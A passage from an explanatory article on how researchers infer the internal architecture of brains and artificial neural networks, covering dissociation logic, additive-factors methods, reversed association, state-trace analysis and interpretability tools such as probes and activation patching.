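# Inferring a system's internal architecture from its behaviour and from internal measurements

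## What is being inferred, and from what evidence?

The architecture of an information-processing system is its components and the connections between them. Psychologists and neuroscientists try to work out the architecture of the human mind and brain. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs, try to do the same for trained models. In machine learning, "architecture" often means the engineers' design, which fixes how many parts a network has and how they connect. Training then determines what the parts do but leaves no description of it, so researchers have to infer the learned components from evidence, much as they do for a brain.

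Attempts to infer a system's architecture from its behaviour go back at least to 1868, when the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders devised the subtraction method. He timed people on one task, timed them again on a task that supposedly required one more mental operation, and took the difference as the duration of that operation. The method presupposes a theory of what each task involves, and Sternberg (2003) points out in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* that the resulting number doesn't test that theory. Cognitive neuropsychology, which compares healthy people with people who have brain damage, has a similar difficulty. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, describes its aim as inferring unobserved features of normal cognition, and argues that what an experimental design can uncover depends largely on the assumptions investigators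 are willing to make beforehand.

### One process or two

In a hypothetical experiment, a sealed box learns printed words, and an experimenter who sees only its scores wants to know whether it contains one process or two. The print is either blurred or sharp, and each word appears either once or five times. The box then performs two tasks. In the recognition task, it picks the studied word out of a pair, so guessing alone yields 50 per cent. In the recall task, it produces the word unaided.

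In the two-process version, process A responds only to the print and adds 2 units to a word's "strength" when the print is sharp. Process B responds only to repetition and adds 1 unit when the word appears five times. Both tasks use the total. In the one-process version, a single process C responds to both print and repetition and produces the strength directly. Both versions use the same two fixed rules, one to convert strength into a recognition score and the other to convert it into a recall score.

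| Print | Appearances | Output of A | Output of B | A + B, or output of C | Recognition | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | One | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| Blurred | Five | 0 | 1 | 1 | 70% | 10% |
| Sharp | One | 2 | 0 | 2 | 85% | 25% |
| Sharp | Five | 2 | 1 | 3 | 90% | 60% |

The scores are identical in every condition. Because both tasks depend only on strength, repeating the experiment with more words would make the scores more precise but bring the experimenter no closer to an answer. This is true even though A and B are entirely separate processes, each with its own input.

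Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, gives a general form for the problem of inferring the number of processes from a single score. Call the inputs F and G. On a two-process account, the score is u·a(F) + v·b(G), where a and b are the operations of the two processes and u and v are constants. On a one-process account, it is w·c(F, G). If all the operations are linear, a suitable choice of c reproduces every score that the two-process account predicts, so scores that fit the two-process account do not establish that there are two processes.

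The versions do differ in what would happen if an experimenter removed one of their parts. Removing A would stop sharp print from helping but leave the effect of repetition. Removing C would abolish both effects. But cutting only the wire that carries information about the print into C would have the same effect as removing A, so the experimenter would need to know where the cut was made.

### Processes, processors and modules

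A process is an operation that the system performs. A processor is the physical part that performs it, such as a brain region or a component of a network. Sternberg compares a description of processes to a flow chart, which shows the order in which operations happen, and a description of processors to a circuit diagram, which shows how the parts of a machine connect. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a cash register. To add two decimal numbers, the register adds the last digits first and carries to the next column when the sum is ten or more. Those steps are processes, and the processor can be either mechanical parts or a silicon chip.

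Counting processors is therefore not the same as counting processes. Henson notes that two processes can share a processor, for instance when signals from elsewhere switch a brain region from one operation to another, and that one process can run in several processors at once. In the box, A and B might occupy the same chip, or C might occupy two. Neither count is enough to determine the function-structure mapping, that is, which processes run in which parts.

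A module is a process that can change without the others changing. According to Sternberg, showing that A and B are modules requires one manipulation that affects A but not B, and another that affects B but not A. This criterion applies to the parts of a single task, unlike the better-known double dissociation, in which two cases of damage affect two tasks in opposite ways. The two-process box meets the criterion, since print affects only A and repetition affects only B, but neither score shows this.

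Philosophers and psychologists often mean something much stronger by "module". For Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 book made the term popular, modules are typically innate, fast, specialised for one kind of content and closed to information from the rest of the mind. In *Modular processes in mind and brain*, Sternberg (2011) describes separate modifiability as a far weaker requirement. He also repeats the vision scientist David Marr's argument for expecting modules of some kind, which is that a designer or evolution could not easily improve a system without nearly independent parts, because a small change in one place would have consequences in many others. This argument is heuristic and does not guarantee modules in any particular brain or network.

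The number of modules in a system also depends on the level of description, because a module may itself consist of modules. Henson discusses a strip of auditory cortex in which neurons at different places respond best to tones of different frequencies. Two spots on the strip perform different processes, one detecting low tones and the other high ones, but the strip as a whole performs one process, coding the frequency of a sound. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim about the number of modules means little without a stated level of description.

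### Three kinds of evidence

Performance is what can be observed of the system from outside, such as the accuracy of its answers, its reaction times or, for a language model, the text it generates and the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Sternberg distinguishes pure measures, which reflect changes in only one process, from composite measures, to which several processes contribute. Both scores in the two-process box are composite. The claim that a measure is pure is part of the theory being tested, and an experimenter cannot confirm it by looking at the measure alone.

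Researchers most often record internal activity in human brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). When neurons in an area become more active, the supply of oxygenated blood to that area rises after a delay. Kahan and Auger (2015) explain that the statistical analysis has to allow for this delay. The scanner measures the resulting blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal in each voxel, a small cube of tissue, so the signal sums activity over a great many neurons and several seconds. Electrodes on the scalp track timing far more closely but mix contributions from different regions. Henson (2005), in *What can functional neuroimaging tell the experimental psychologist?*, treats imaging data as one more dependent variable alongside behaviour, on the assumption that functions map systematically onto brain structures.

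In an artificial network the counterpart is an activation, the number that a unit puts out for a given input. Most current language models are transformers, and their activations come from a few kinds of component. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each transformer layer reads the vectors, computes an update and adds it to them, using two sorts of parts:

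- An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token it assigns weights, which sum to one, to that token and the tokens before it, and then brings in a correspondingly weighted mixture of information from those positions. A head that puts most of its weight on "Maria" when it processes "she" can carry information about Maria to the pronoun. A layer runs many heads side by side, each with its own learned way of setting the weights.
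- A feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to obtain the values of a large number of hidden units, passes these through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result back down to the original size.

After the last transformer layer, the model converts the vector of the most recent token into a probability for every possible next token.

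A probe is a small model, often linear, that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations without changing the network. To find out whether a layer carries the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, they record that layer's activations for many sentences, label each subject singular or plural, train the probe on some of the sentences and test it on the rest. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls the method essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis in brain imaging, which looks for information in the pattern of activity across many voxels. A successful probe shows that the information is recoverable, but not whether the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress this gap for both brains and networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

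Intervention means changing something inside a system and observing the consequences. A lesion removes or disables part of a brain, whether by stroke, surgery or an experimenter's action. The term also covers simulated damage in a model of the mind. An ablation removes or disables a single component of a network. Researchers commonly ablate an attention head by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many texts, so that the output no longer depends on the current text.

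Activation replacement (called activation patching in the technical literature) is more selective. The researcher runs the network on one text and saves the activation at a chosen place, then runs it on a second text and overwrites the activation there with the saved one. If the output moves towards the answer that suited the first text, the saved activation carried something the answer depends on. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to optogenetics, a technique for controlling genetically targeted neurons with light. In healthy people, magnetic pulses through the skull can briefly disturb a brain region.

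A region may be active whenever a process occurs even if the process doesn't need it, so recordings alone can't establish that the region is necessary. Sternberg regards interference with the process after stimulation or damage as better evidence. It is harder to determine what the region contributes. The same drop in performance may fit several accounts of the missing operation, and Hu and colleagues observe that the drop reflects both the targeted part and how the rest of the system responds to its loss.

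### From a process to a score

An experimenter records a score or a signal and can't observe the output of the process directly. The rule that turns the output into that record is the measurement function. The box has two, one for recognition and one for recall, and an experimenter who ignored them would misjudge the effect of repetition. Showing a word five times always adds exactly one unit of strength, whether the word is blurred or sharp, but the measurement functions make the benefit appear to depend on the print. Repetition raises recognition scores by 20 points for blurred words and 5 for sharp ones, which suggests that it helps more when the print is poor. It raises recall scores by 5 points for blurred words and 35 for sharp ones, which suggests the opposite.

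Nothing about this is peculiar to memory. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, take the case of a driver with 100 kilometres to go. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, although the increase in speed is the same. They make a parallel point about reaction times with the diffusion model, a widely used theory of two-choice decisions in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. The model supplies an explicit measurement function:

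mean reaction time = t + (h / 2v) × tanh(hv / 2s²)

Here v is the rate at which evidence accumulates, h the distance between the two thresholds, s the amount of noise, and t the time for everything besides the decision, such as pressing the key. With the values that Wagenmakers and colleagues use (t = 0.3 seconds, h = 0.14, s = 0.1), raising v from 0.1 to 0.2 shortens the mean time by about 113 milliseconds, while raising v from 0.3 to 0.4 shortens it by about 53 milliseconds.

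Researchers often lack a formula of this kind. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, observed that most theories of memory do not specify the function from a theoretical quantity to the probability of a correct response. They assume only that it is monotonic, meaning that it always rises or always falls. Henson thinks it prudent to assume no more than this about the whole chain from a process, through the firing of neurons and the response of blood vessels, to the scanner's reading of the BOLD signal. The assumption preserves only order, so if recall is better in one condition than in another, memory strength is greater there too, but the size of the difference in recall does not determine the size of the difference in strength.

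Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, argue that experimental effects would mean nothing without some constraint on the measurement function. Better performance could then reflect more of the underlying quantity, less of it or the same amount. They concede that the assumption of monotonicity can fail. For example, when people report whether a faint signal was present, the proportion of correct answers is highest at an intermediate willingness to say "yes" and falls on either side. Their remedy is to choose other measures, here the rates of correct detections and false alarms, which both rise steadily with the willingness to say "yes".

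### Brains and artificial networks as objects of study

Artificial networks are much easier to study than brains. Researchers with access to a model can read every activation for any input, run the same input again under the same conditions, alter any part, and restore it by loading the saved copy. Very little of this is possible with brains. Noninvasive recordings blend the activity of many neurons. Strokes and injuries differ from patient to patient, seldom follow the boundaries of a processor, and usually cannot be undone. By the time a psychologist tests the patient, the rest of the brain may have adapted. Researchers rarely have a record of how the patient performed before the damage, so they have to compare the patient with other people.

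A researcher with full access to a system's internal measurements still has to infer which processes they belong to. The choice of unit is also open, because a process might correspond to a single hidden unit, an attention head, a group of heads or a pattern spread over a whole layer. Hu and colleagues recommend treating that choice as a hypothesis to test, and point to earlier disputes in neuroscience over whether single neurons or populations of neurons explain perception.

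Internal measurements still require measurement functions. An activation is an exact number, but its relation to the output of a supposed process is as uncertain as the relation between recall and memory strength. A probe's accuracy is also a score with its own measurement function. So is the effect of replacing an activation, which can vary with how researchers alter the input and which quantity they report, such as the probability of the right answer or its lead over a wrong one.

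## Which patterns of performance rule out a single process?

Neuropsychologists often start from a patient who fails one task and manages another, such as someone who can repeat a telephone number but cannot remember what they did an hour ago. This pattern, in which damage affects task A more than task B, is called a single dissociation. On its own, it is weak evidence that the tasks depend on separate processes, in this case short-term and long-term memory, and that the injury damaged only one of them.

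Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, use the example of a damaged knee to explain why losing one ability while keeping another doesn't rule out a single process. Someone with a bad knee may walk normally but be unable to run. Both activities use the knee, but running puts more load on it. Similarly, long-term memory might demand more than short-term memory from a system that serves both, or it might depend on short-term memory.

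Neuropsychologists call a dissociation of this kind a resource artefact. Suppose two tasks draw on one resource, of which a healthy person has 10 units. Task A needs 9 units and task B needs 4. An injury that destroys half the resource leaves 5 units, enough for task B but not for task A. Choosing tasks that healthy people find equally easy doesn't solve the problem, because both scores may be near their maximum while the resource is intact and then fall at different rates as it shrinks.

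### Double dissociations

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber set out the standard remedy in 1955. If a lesion disturbs visual discrimination more than discrimination by touch, vision may just be more vulnerable. A different lesion that disturbs touch and spares vision rules out that explanation. Teuber called the pair of results a double dissociation.

Tim Shallice developed the argument in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, using curves that relate performance on a task to the amount of resource available. Suppose patient 1 scores 90 on task A and 40 on task B, and patient 2 scores 40 on A and 90 on B. Let r be the amount of the resource a patient has left, and let g and h be the functions that turn r into scores on A and B.

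1. Patient 1 scores higher than patient 2 on task A. If g always rises with r, patient 1 must have more of the resource.
2. If h also always rises with r, patient 1 must score at least as high as patient 2 on task B.
3. Patient 1 scores 40 on task B and patient 2 scores 90, which contradicts step 2.

A single resource therefore cannot explain the scores if performance on both tasks improves with more of it. The proof compares the two patients on each task, as Shallice insisted. It is not enough that each patient's weaker task is different. Suppose healthy people score 95 on both tasks, patient 1 scores 90 on task A and 80 on task B, and patient 2 scores 40 and 60. Patient 1 has lost more on task B and patient 2 has lost more on task A, so the results meet the usual definition of a double dissociation. But patient 1 scores higher than patient 2 on both tasks, so a single resource can explain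 all four scores if patient 1 has more of it left.

The proof fails if one score may fall as the underlying quantity rises. Suppose that task A is to recognise words from a list the patient has studied, and task B is to reject words that were not on it. Patient 1 says "yes" readily, so accepts 90 per cent of the studied words but rejects only 40 per cent of the new ones. Patient 2 says "yes" reluctantly and has the opposite scores. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, the ability to tell the two kinds of word apart is

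d′ = z(proportion of studied words accepted) − z(proportion of new words accepted)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. For patient 1 this is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. For patient 2 it is −0.25 − (−1.28), which is also 1.03. The patients' memories are equally good, and a single quantity, their willingness to say "yes", produces the whole double dissociation. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, accordingly allow crossed scores to count against a single process only when both scores change in the same direction with its output.

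The proof also assumes that g and h are the same for both patients. If patient 2 was always poor at task A, some of the difference between the patients existed before the injury. Even a sound double dissociation shows only that the patients differ in more than one respect, not that each task has its own process. Some networks without separate modules also produce double dissociations.

Real cases are rarely so clean. Malharin and colleagues note that many researchers accept disproportionate impairments, in which each patient is impaired on both tasks but much more on one. The proof still applies if one patient scores higher on the first task and the other scores higher on the second, because it uses only the order of the scores. For example, it would apply if one patient scored 60 and 30 on the two tasks and the other scored 30 and 60.

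### Additive effects on a single measure

Experimenters who study healthy people can't remove a process, but they can slow it down. Sternberg based the additive-factors method on this idea in the late 1960s. Donders had compared tasks with and without an extra operation, whereas Sternberg kept the operations the same and varied how long they took.

Suppose a task consists of two stages, one after the other. Factor F affects only the duration of stage A, and factor G affects only the duration of stage B. The total reaction time is then

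T(F, G) = a(F) + b(G) + t

where t is the time for everything else. Changing F adds the same number of milliseconds whatever the level of G, so the effects of the two factors are additive. If the experimenter finds instead that F matters more at one level of G than at another, some part of the theory must be wrong. Perhaps one factor affects both stages, or perhaps the stages overlap in time.

Henson discusses an experiment by Pinel and colleagues in which people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than a target. The experimenters varied the distance between the number and the target, and whether the number appeared as a numeral or as a word. The two factors had additive effects on reaction time. The following invented times have the same form:

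| Format | Far from target | Intermediate | Close to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 450 ms | 470 ms | 500 ms |
| Word | 510 ms | 530 ms | 560 ms |

People always take 60 milliseconds longer to respond to a word than to a numeral. This fits the idea that they first identify the number and then compare it with the target, but Henson points out that one process would give the same times, just as it gave the same scores in the box. Let a single quantity, E, represent the difficulty of an item. An intermediate distance adds 20 to E, a close one adds 50, and a word adds 60. A single process that takes 450 + E milliseconds reproduces every entry in the table.

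Henson argues that additive effects do not imply modules, even though modules may imply additive effects. He doesn't accuse Sternberg of confusing the two, since Sternberg describes additivity only as support for a combined hypothesis about the processes and how they contribute to the measure. They disagree about how strong that support is. A theory with two separate stages allows only additive effects, so it could have failed the test, and passing gives it some support. The one-process account is also compatible with additivity, but it would have been compatible with many other results. Additivity is therefore a reason to prefer the two-stage theory, but it doesn't rule out a single process.

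The support also depends on the scale. In the table, a word adds 60 milliseconds at every distance. This is 13 per cent of the time for far numbers and 12 per cent for close ones, so the effects would not be additive on a logarithmic scale. Reaction time is better here than measures such as percentage recalled, because the durations of successive stages add up in milliseconds. There is no comparable reason to expect the contributions of two memory processes to add up in percentage points.

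### Why a crossover is not enough

Many psychologists regard a crossover interaction as much stronger evidence than additivity. In a crossover, a factor raises the score under one condition and lowers it under another. No monotonic measurement function can create or remove such a reversal. Henson argues that a crossover on one measure is still compatible with a single process.

Suppose an experiment on attention tests rested and tired people, some in silence and others in loud noise. Suppose also that rest and noise each add one unit of arousal, and that a single process works best at moderate arousal.

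| Sleep | Sound | Arousal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | Silence | 0 | 60 |
| Tired | Noise | 1 | 80 |
| Rested | Silence | 1 | 80 |
| Rested | Noise | 2 | 60 |

Noise raises tired people's scores by 20 points and lowers rested people's scores by 20. A single process produces both effects, because its output rises and then falls as arousal increases.

This doesn't break the assumption of monotonicity, which concerns only the step from the process's output to the score. The step from the experimental conditions to the output can take any form. Henson thinks it should usually be nonlinear, because a chain of linear operations does nothing that a single one couldn't. With only one measure, the experimenter can attribute any pattern to the unknown operation of one process. A second measure limits this freedom, because the process has the same output in a given condition whichever measure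 the experimenter takes.

### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, built a test on this fact. They pointed out that single processes can mimic both single and double dissociations, and proposed looking instead for a reversed association, in which two measures move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. For example:

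| Condition | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Both measures rise from condition 1 to condition 2. From condition 2 to condition 3, A rises and B falls. Suppose that one process produces both measures, and call its outputs in the three conditions p₁, p₂ and p₃. Each measure must either always rise or always fall with the output, which leaves four possibilities:

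- If both measures rise with the output, the scores on A require p₁ < p₂ < p₃. B should then be highest in condition 3, but it drops there from 0.65 to 0.50.
- If both measures fall with the output, the scores on A require p₁ > p₂ > p₃. B should again be highest in condition 3, and it is not.
- If A rises and B falls with the output, then p₁ < p₂ < p₃, and B should be lowest in condition 3 and highest in condition 1. In fact it is lowest in condition 1.
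- If A falls and B rises with the output, then p₁ > p₂ > p₃, and B should again be highest in condition 1. It is not.

No pair of monotonic functions fits the scores, whatever the functions' shape and however the conditions affect the process. This argument depends only on the order of the scores. If B had instead been 0.65, 0.50 and 0.40, one process would have been enough, with A rising and B falling as its output increased.

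The comparison between conditions 1 and 2 replaces the assumption, needed for the double dissociation, that both scores change in the same direction as the resource increases. Healthy controls can provide such a comparison. Suppose they score 95 on both tasks, while patient 1 scores 90 and 40 and patient 2 scores 40 and 90. Controls score higher than patient 1 on both tasks, which is a positive association, and the two patients differ in opposite directions on the two tasks. Together these comparisons form a reversed association, so the conclusion no longer depends on both scores rising with the resource.

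A double dissociation doesn't rule out a single process if each patient is perfectly normal on the spared task. A single quantity can produce this pattern if its healthy value lies in the middle of its range, too little of it impairs only task A, and too much impairs only task B. As long as each score can level off over part of the range, this quantity also accounts for the controls' normal scores on both tasks. A small but real deficit on the spared task would be better evidence against a single process than no deficit.

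Dunn and Kirsner went further, claiming that a reversed association requires functionally independent processes, meaning that the output of one does not determine the output of the other. Kadlec and van Rooij disproved this with a counterexample. In a simple version, one process outputs p and the other outputs −p², so the first output determines the second. Measure B equals p, and measure A equals the sum of the two outputs, p − p². When B is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, A is 0.16, 0.25 and 0.09. A rises and then falls as B rises, even though A increases with each output when the other is held fixed, and the second output falls steadily as the first increases.

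An experimenter therefore needs further assumptions to infer independence. According to Kadlec and van Rooij, it is enough to assume that each measure reflects only one process and that any dependence between the processes would be monotonic. Alternatively, it is enough to assume that the functions involved all increase or all decrease.

### Two factors with selective effects

Henson describes another pattern that counts against a single process, in which one factor affects only one measure and another factor affects only the other. Sternberg's criterion for modules requires the same pattern. The box from the opening example could show it if the experimenter found better measures than recognition and recall. These might be the box's ratings of how clear a word looked and its estimates of how often the word appeared.

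| Print | Appearances | Clarity rating | Frequency estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | One | 3 | 2 |
| Blurred | Five | 3 | 6 |
| Sharp | One | 7 | 2 |
| Sharp | Five | 7 | 6 |

Print affects only the clarity rating, and repetition affects only the frequency estimate. Henson points out that this interpretation requires accepting two null results: that print has no effect on the frequency estimate, and that repetition has none on the clarity rating.

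The claim that the effects are selective depends on those null results, but the case against a single process requires only differences. Between the blurred word shown five times and the sharp word shown once, clarity rises from 3 to 7 and the frequency estimate falls from 6 to 2. Between the blurred word shown once and the sharp word shown five times, both measures rise. Together, these four conditions show a reversed association, which would remain even if print had a small effect on the frequency estimate.

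### State-trace analysis

State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, generalises the test for a reversed association. The experimenter plots one measure against the other, with one point for each condition. If both measures depend only on a single quantity, the points lie on a curve, and if both measures are monotonic in that quantity, the curve always rises or always falls. Points that fit no such curve are evidence against a single quantity. The analysis doesn't depend on which factor produced which point, so it requires no theory of how the conditions affect the process.

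Applied to the box's original scores, the plot has recognition on one axis and recall on the other, with points at (50, 5), (70, 10), (85, 25) and (90, 60). They lie on a rising curve, although the two-process version of the box contains two separately modifiable processes. Dunn and colleagues distinguish several ways in which this can happen:

- The experiment may change only one of the quantities involved, as it would if every word were sharp.
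- The quantities may combine in the same way in both measures. This is the case with the box, whose recognition and recall scores both depend on the sum of A and B.
- The conditions may change the quantities in step. Dunn and colleagues imagine observers who detect faint lights and always set their willingness to say "yes" at the point that minimises errors. That setting is then exactly half of d′, so any change in d′ changes both.

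A plot that fits a single curve is therefore consistent with one process but doesn't establish that there is only one. Dunn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with other factors, because a coincidence between two quantities is unlikely to hold across many different manipulations. For the box, however, new conditions would never help as long as the experimenter kept the same two measures.

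Because real data are noisy, points generated by a single process will rarely fall exactly on a monotonic curve. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) describes the usual test, conjoint monotonic regression. A program first finds the values that come closest to the observed means while putting the conditions in the same order on both measures. It then generates many artificial data sets with those values as the true means, and records how badly each fits a monotonic curve. If very few of them fit as badly as the real data, the experimenter rejects the hypothesis that a single quantity underlies both measures.

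If all the means are equally precise, the closest fit to the reversed association above replaces the B scores of 0.65 and 0.50 with their average, 0.575, which moves each score by 0.075. Noise would seldom produce such a discrepancy if the standard errors were 0.02, but often would if they were 0.10. *Fleeting Perceptual Experience and the Possibility of Recalling Without Seeing* instead advocates a Bayesian comparison of monotonic and non-monotonic models, arguing that the question is which of them fits the data better.

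Averaging over people can mislead whichever test is used. Suppose a change in conditions raises A by 1 point and B by 10 for one person, and lowers A by 5 and B by 1 for another. Each person's scores move along a rising curve, but on average A falls by 2 and B rises by 4.5. The averages can therefore suggest that the scores depend on two quantities when each person's scores depend on only one.

### Two applications

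Stephens and colleagues applied the test to evidence from two fields in which psychologists had inferred separate processes from dissociations. One case was an experiment by Evans and Curtis-Holmes in which people judged whether arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions were logically valid. Under time pressure, validity had less effect on people's answers and believability had more. Psychologists had interpreted this as evidence for a fast, intuitive process and a slow, deliberate one.

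Plotting the rate of "valid" answers under time pressure against the rate without it gives four points, one for each combination of validity and believability. The points fall very close to a single rising curve. One judgement of how strong the argument seems could therefore produce both sets of answers, if time pressure changes how people turn that judgement into a response. Stephens and colleagues examined data from nine papers on reasoning and 28 on category learning that dual-process psychologists had cited as important evidence. Under the new test, much of the support for two processes in reasoning disappeared, as did most of the support in category learning.

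*Interactions of working and long-term memory* (Bartsch, Mizrak and Oberauer, 2026) reports the opposite result. In the first experiment, 50 people saw between two and six pairs of words and pictures and then had to pick the right partner for a word or a picture. The experimenters could make the task harder by reusing the same few words and pictures, so that memories of earlier trials interfered, or by giving people 15 seconds of arithmetic before the test. Without arithmetic, interference lowered accuracy for four or six pairs but not for two or three. Without interference, arithmetic clearly lowered accuracy only for two pairs.

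This is a double dissociation, and Bartsch and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't by itself exclude a unitary memory. They therefore plotted accuracy for large sets against accuracy for small ones for each of the four combinations of interference and arithmetic. The points departed significantly from a monotonic curve (p < 0.001). A second experiment, in which 40 people remembered the colours of objects, gave the same result (p = 0.002). They also fitted the data from the first experiment with SIMPLE, a model in which recall depends on how distinct a memory is in time from its neighbours. The model's four predicted points lay on a single rising line, so it couldn't reproduce the result.

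These experiments are good evidence against any theory in which one quantity, such as memory strength, raises accuracy for both small and large sets. Bartsch and colleagues conclude that working memory and long-term memory contribute separately. That is a plausible interpretation of the second quantity, but it relies on earlier research about what interference and arithmetic affect, and the plot alone would fit other interpretations.

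### Ashby's criticism and the replies

Ashby (2014), in *Is State-Trace Analysis an Appropriate Tool*, objected to using state-trace analysis to count cognitive systems. As Dunn and colleagues summarise his case, he argued that the method often fails to distinguish one varying quantity from several, can't distinguish one system from several in any case, and lacks the statistical power to reject the hypothesis that only one quantity varies.

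The first objection is to the assumption of monotonicity, which Dunn and colleagues defend but admit can fail. When the points don't fit a monotonic curve, researchers must decide whether a second quantity or a failure of monotonicity is the more reasonable explanation.

Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, give an example in which the failure is plausible. In a well-known theory of categorisation, people sort objects by their similarity to remembered examples, and a single number, w, is the share of attention they pay to the first of two features. In task A only the first feature matters, so performance improves steadily as w goes from 0 to 1. In task B both features matter equally, so performance improves until w reaches 0.5 and then declines. Changing w alone can therefore produce a reversed association between the two tasks.

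Ashby and Bamber therefore prefer to ask whether the points lie on one curve of any shape. In their analysis, this is enough to identify a single varying quantity, as long as different values of the quantity give different points and small changes in it have small effects. This test requires many more points. A curve with a hump can pass through any three points with different values of A, including those in the table for reversed association, so an experiment with only three conditions cannot rule out a single quantity under this weaker assumption.

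The two sides disagree less about the second objection than their exchange suggests. Dunn and colleagues had already said that the method can't determine whether several quantities belong to one system or to several. A single process may have two adjustable properties. For example, a person detecting faint lights has both an ability to tell signal from noise and a willingness to say "yes". Ashby and Bamber generate every kind of plot, from a single rising curve to a scatter of points, using both a single-system model and a dual-system model, which shows how little the plots reveal about how many systems produced them.

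A cannonball's flight depends on two quantities, its speed on leaving the barrel and the angle of the barrel. One observer might call the flight a single process governed by Newton's laws. Another might distinguish the process that sets the speed from the one that sets the direction, and a third might distinguish vertical from horizontal motion. All three agree on the physics and the number of quantities but disagree about what counts as a process, and no plot can settle that. Defining a module as a separately modifiable process avoids some of this vagueness, but it requires evidence about which manipulation changes which process.

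Ashby's point about statistical power is harder to dismiss. He suspects that many apparently single curves come from experiments too imprecise to detect a second quantity. Dunn and colleagues answer that they had detected two quantities in a category-learning experiment by varying the number of trials and the delay before feedback. Their result shows that the test can detect a second quantity, but not that it would have done so in the studies where it found none. The dissociations that Stephens and colleagues reclassified are therefore no longer good evidence for two processes, but they are not evidence for a single process either.

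If a theory with several systems predicts ten dissociations in advance, all ten occur, and no known single-system theory explains them all, Ashby also thinks that together they strongly support the theory, even if each is weak evidence alone. Dunn and colleagues reply that even a hundred dissociations provide no support if each fits a single curve. They regard a dissociation that depends on the absence of an effect as especially uninformative, because the missing effect may really be a small one. A single quantity that improves both tasks can explain a small effect in the same direction as the effect on the other task, but not one in the opposite direction.

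Their reply is right about each experiment taken separately. But even if each of ten experiments fits a single curve, the curves, or the quantities underlying them, could differ between experiments. If the experiments use the same two measures, researchers can check this by plotting all the points together. If they use different measures, a single-process theory still has to explain all ten results with one consistent account of what varies, and Ashby can reasonably ask for that account.

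The argument resumed after Stephens and colleagues published their reanalysis. Ashby (2019) repeated that the method was not designed to count systems. In *State-trace analysis* (2020), Stephens and colleagues defended the method as an improvement on existing ways of drawing conclusions about unobservable processes from the order of scores, though they did not regard it as the final arbiter between theories.

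### What each pattern excludes

In the table below, "one process" means a process that affects every measure through a single output.

| Pattern | What it excludes | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single dissociation | Nothing about the number of processes | None |
| Each patient worse on a different task, but one patient ahead on both | Nothing about the number of processes | None |
| Double dissociation in which the patients' scores cross | One process or resource | Both scores rise with it, and the same functions apply to both patients |
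| Additive effects of two factors on one measure | Nothing about the number of processes | None |
| Non-additive effects of two factors on one measure | Two processes, each affected by one factor, whose contributions add up | The measure reflects their sum on a linear scale |
| Crossover interaction on one measure | One process whose output always rises with the sum of its inputs | The measure is monotonic in the output |
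| Reversed association between two measures | One process | Both measures are monotonic in its output, in either direction |
| Selective effects of two factors on two measures | One process | Both measures are monotonic in its output, in either direction |
| State trace on a single rising or falling curve | Nothing conclusively, since several quantities can produce it | None |
| State trace on a single curve that rises and falls | One process | Both measures are monotonic in its output |
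| State trace that fits no single curve of any shape | One varying quantity | Different values give different points, and small changes have small effects |

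## Can a system without separate modules show a double dissociation?

In 1977 Patterson and Marcel described a patient, PW, who could read 67 per cent of concrete words (such as "rope") but 13 per cent of abstract words (such as "role"). Four years later Elizabeth Warrington described CAV, who read 36 per cent of concrete words but 55 per cent of abstract ones. Warrington and Shallice also tested four people recovering from herpes simplex encephalitis, a brain infection, and found one who understood abstract words significantly better than concrete ones.

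The scores of PW and CAV cross. This is evidence against a single resource if the word lists, which different researchers gave them, were equally difficult. Some neuropsychologists have gone further and inferred that the reading system has separate modules for concrete and abstract words.

### Damaging a network that reads

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, tested this inference by damaging an artificial network that has no such modules. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, had built the network to imitate a reading disorder in which patients make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and read concrete words better than abstract ones.

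The network converts spelling to sound by way of meaning. It has 32 units for letters in particular positions, 98 semantic units for features of meaning, and 61 units for speech sounds. Ten hidden units connect the letter units to the semantic units, and another ten connect the semantic units to the speech units. The semantic units also exchange signals with ten "clean-up" units, and the speech units do the same with a separate set of ten. Plaut and Shallice trained the network on 40 words.

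The network computes the meaning of a word in two steps. The direct pathway, from the letters through the hidden units, produces a rough version of the meaning. The clean-up pathway then corrects this version over several cycles, until the semantic units settle into a pattern learned in training.

Both pathways handle every word, but damaging them had different effects. Removing 20 per cent of the connections from the letters to the hidden units severely impaired reading of abstract words but left concrete words relatively intact. Removing 70 per cent of the connections from the semantic units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones.

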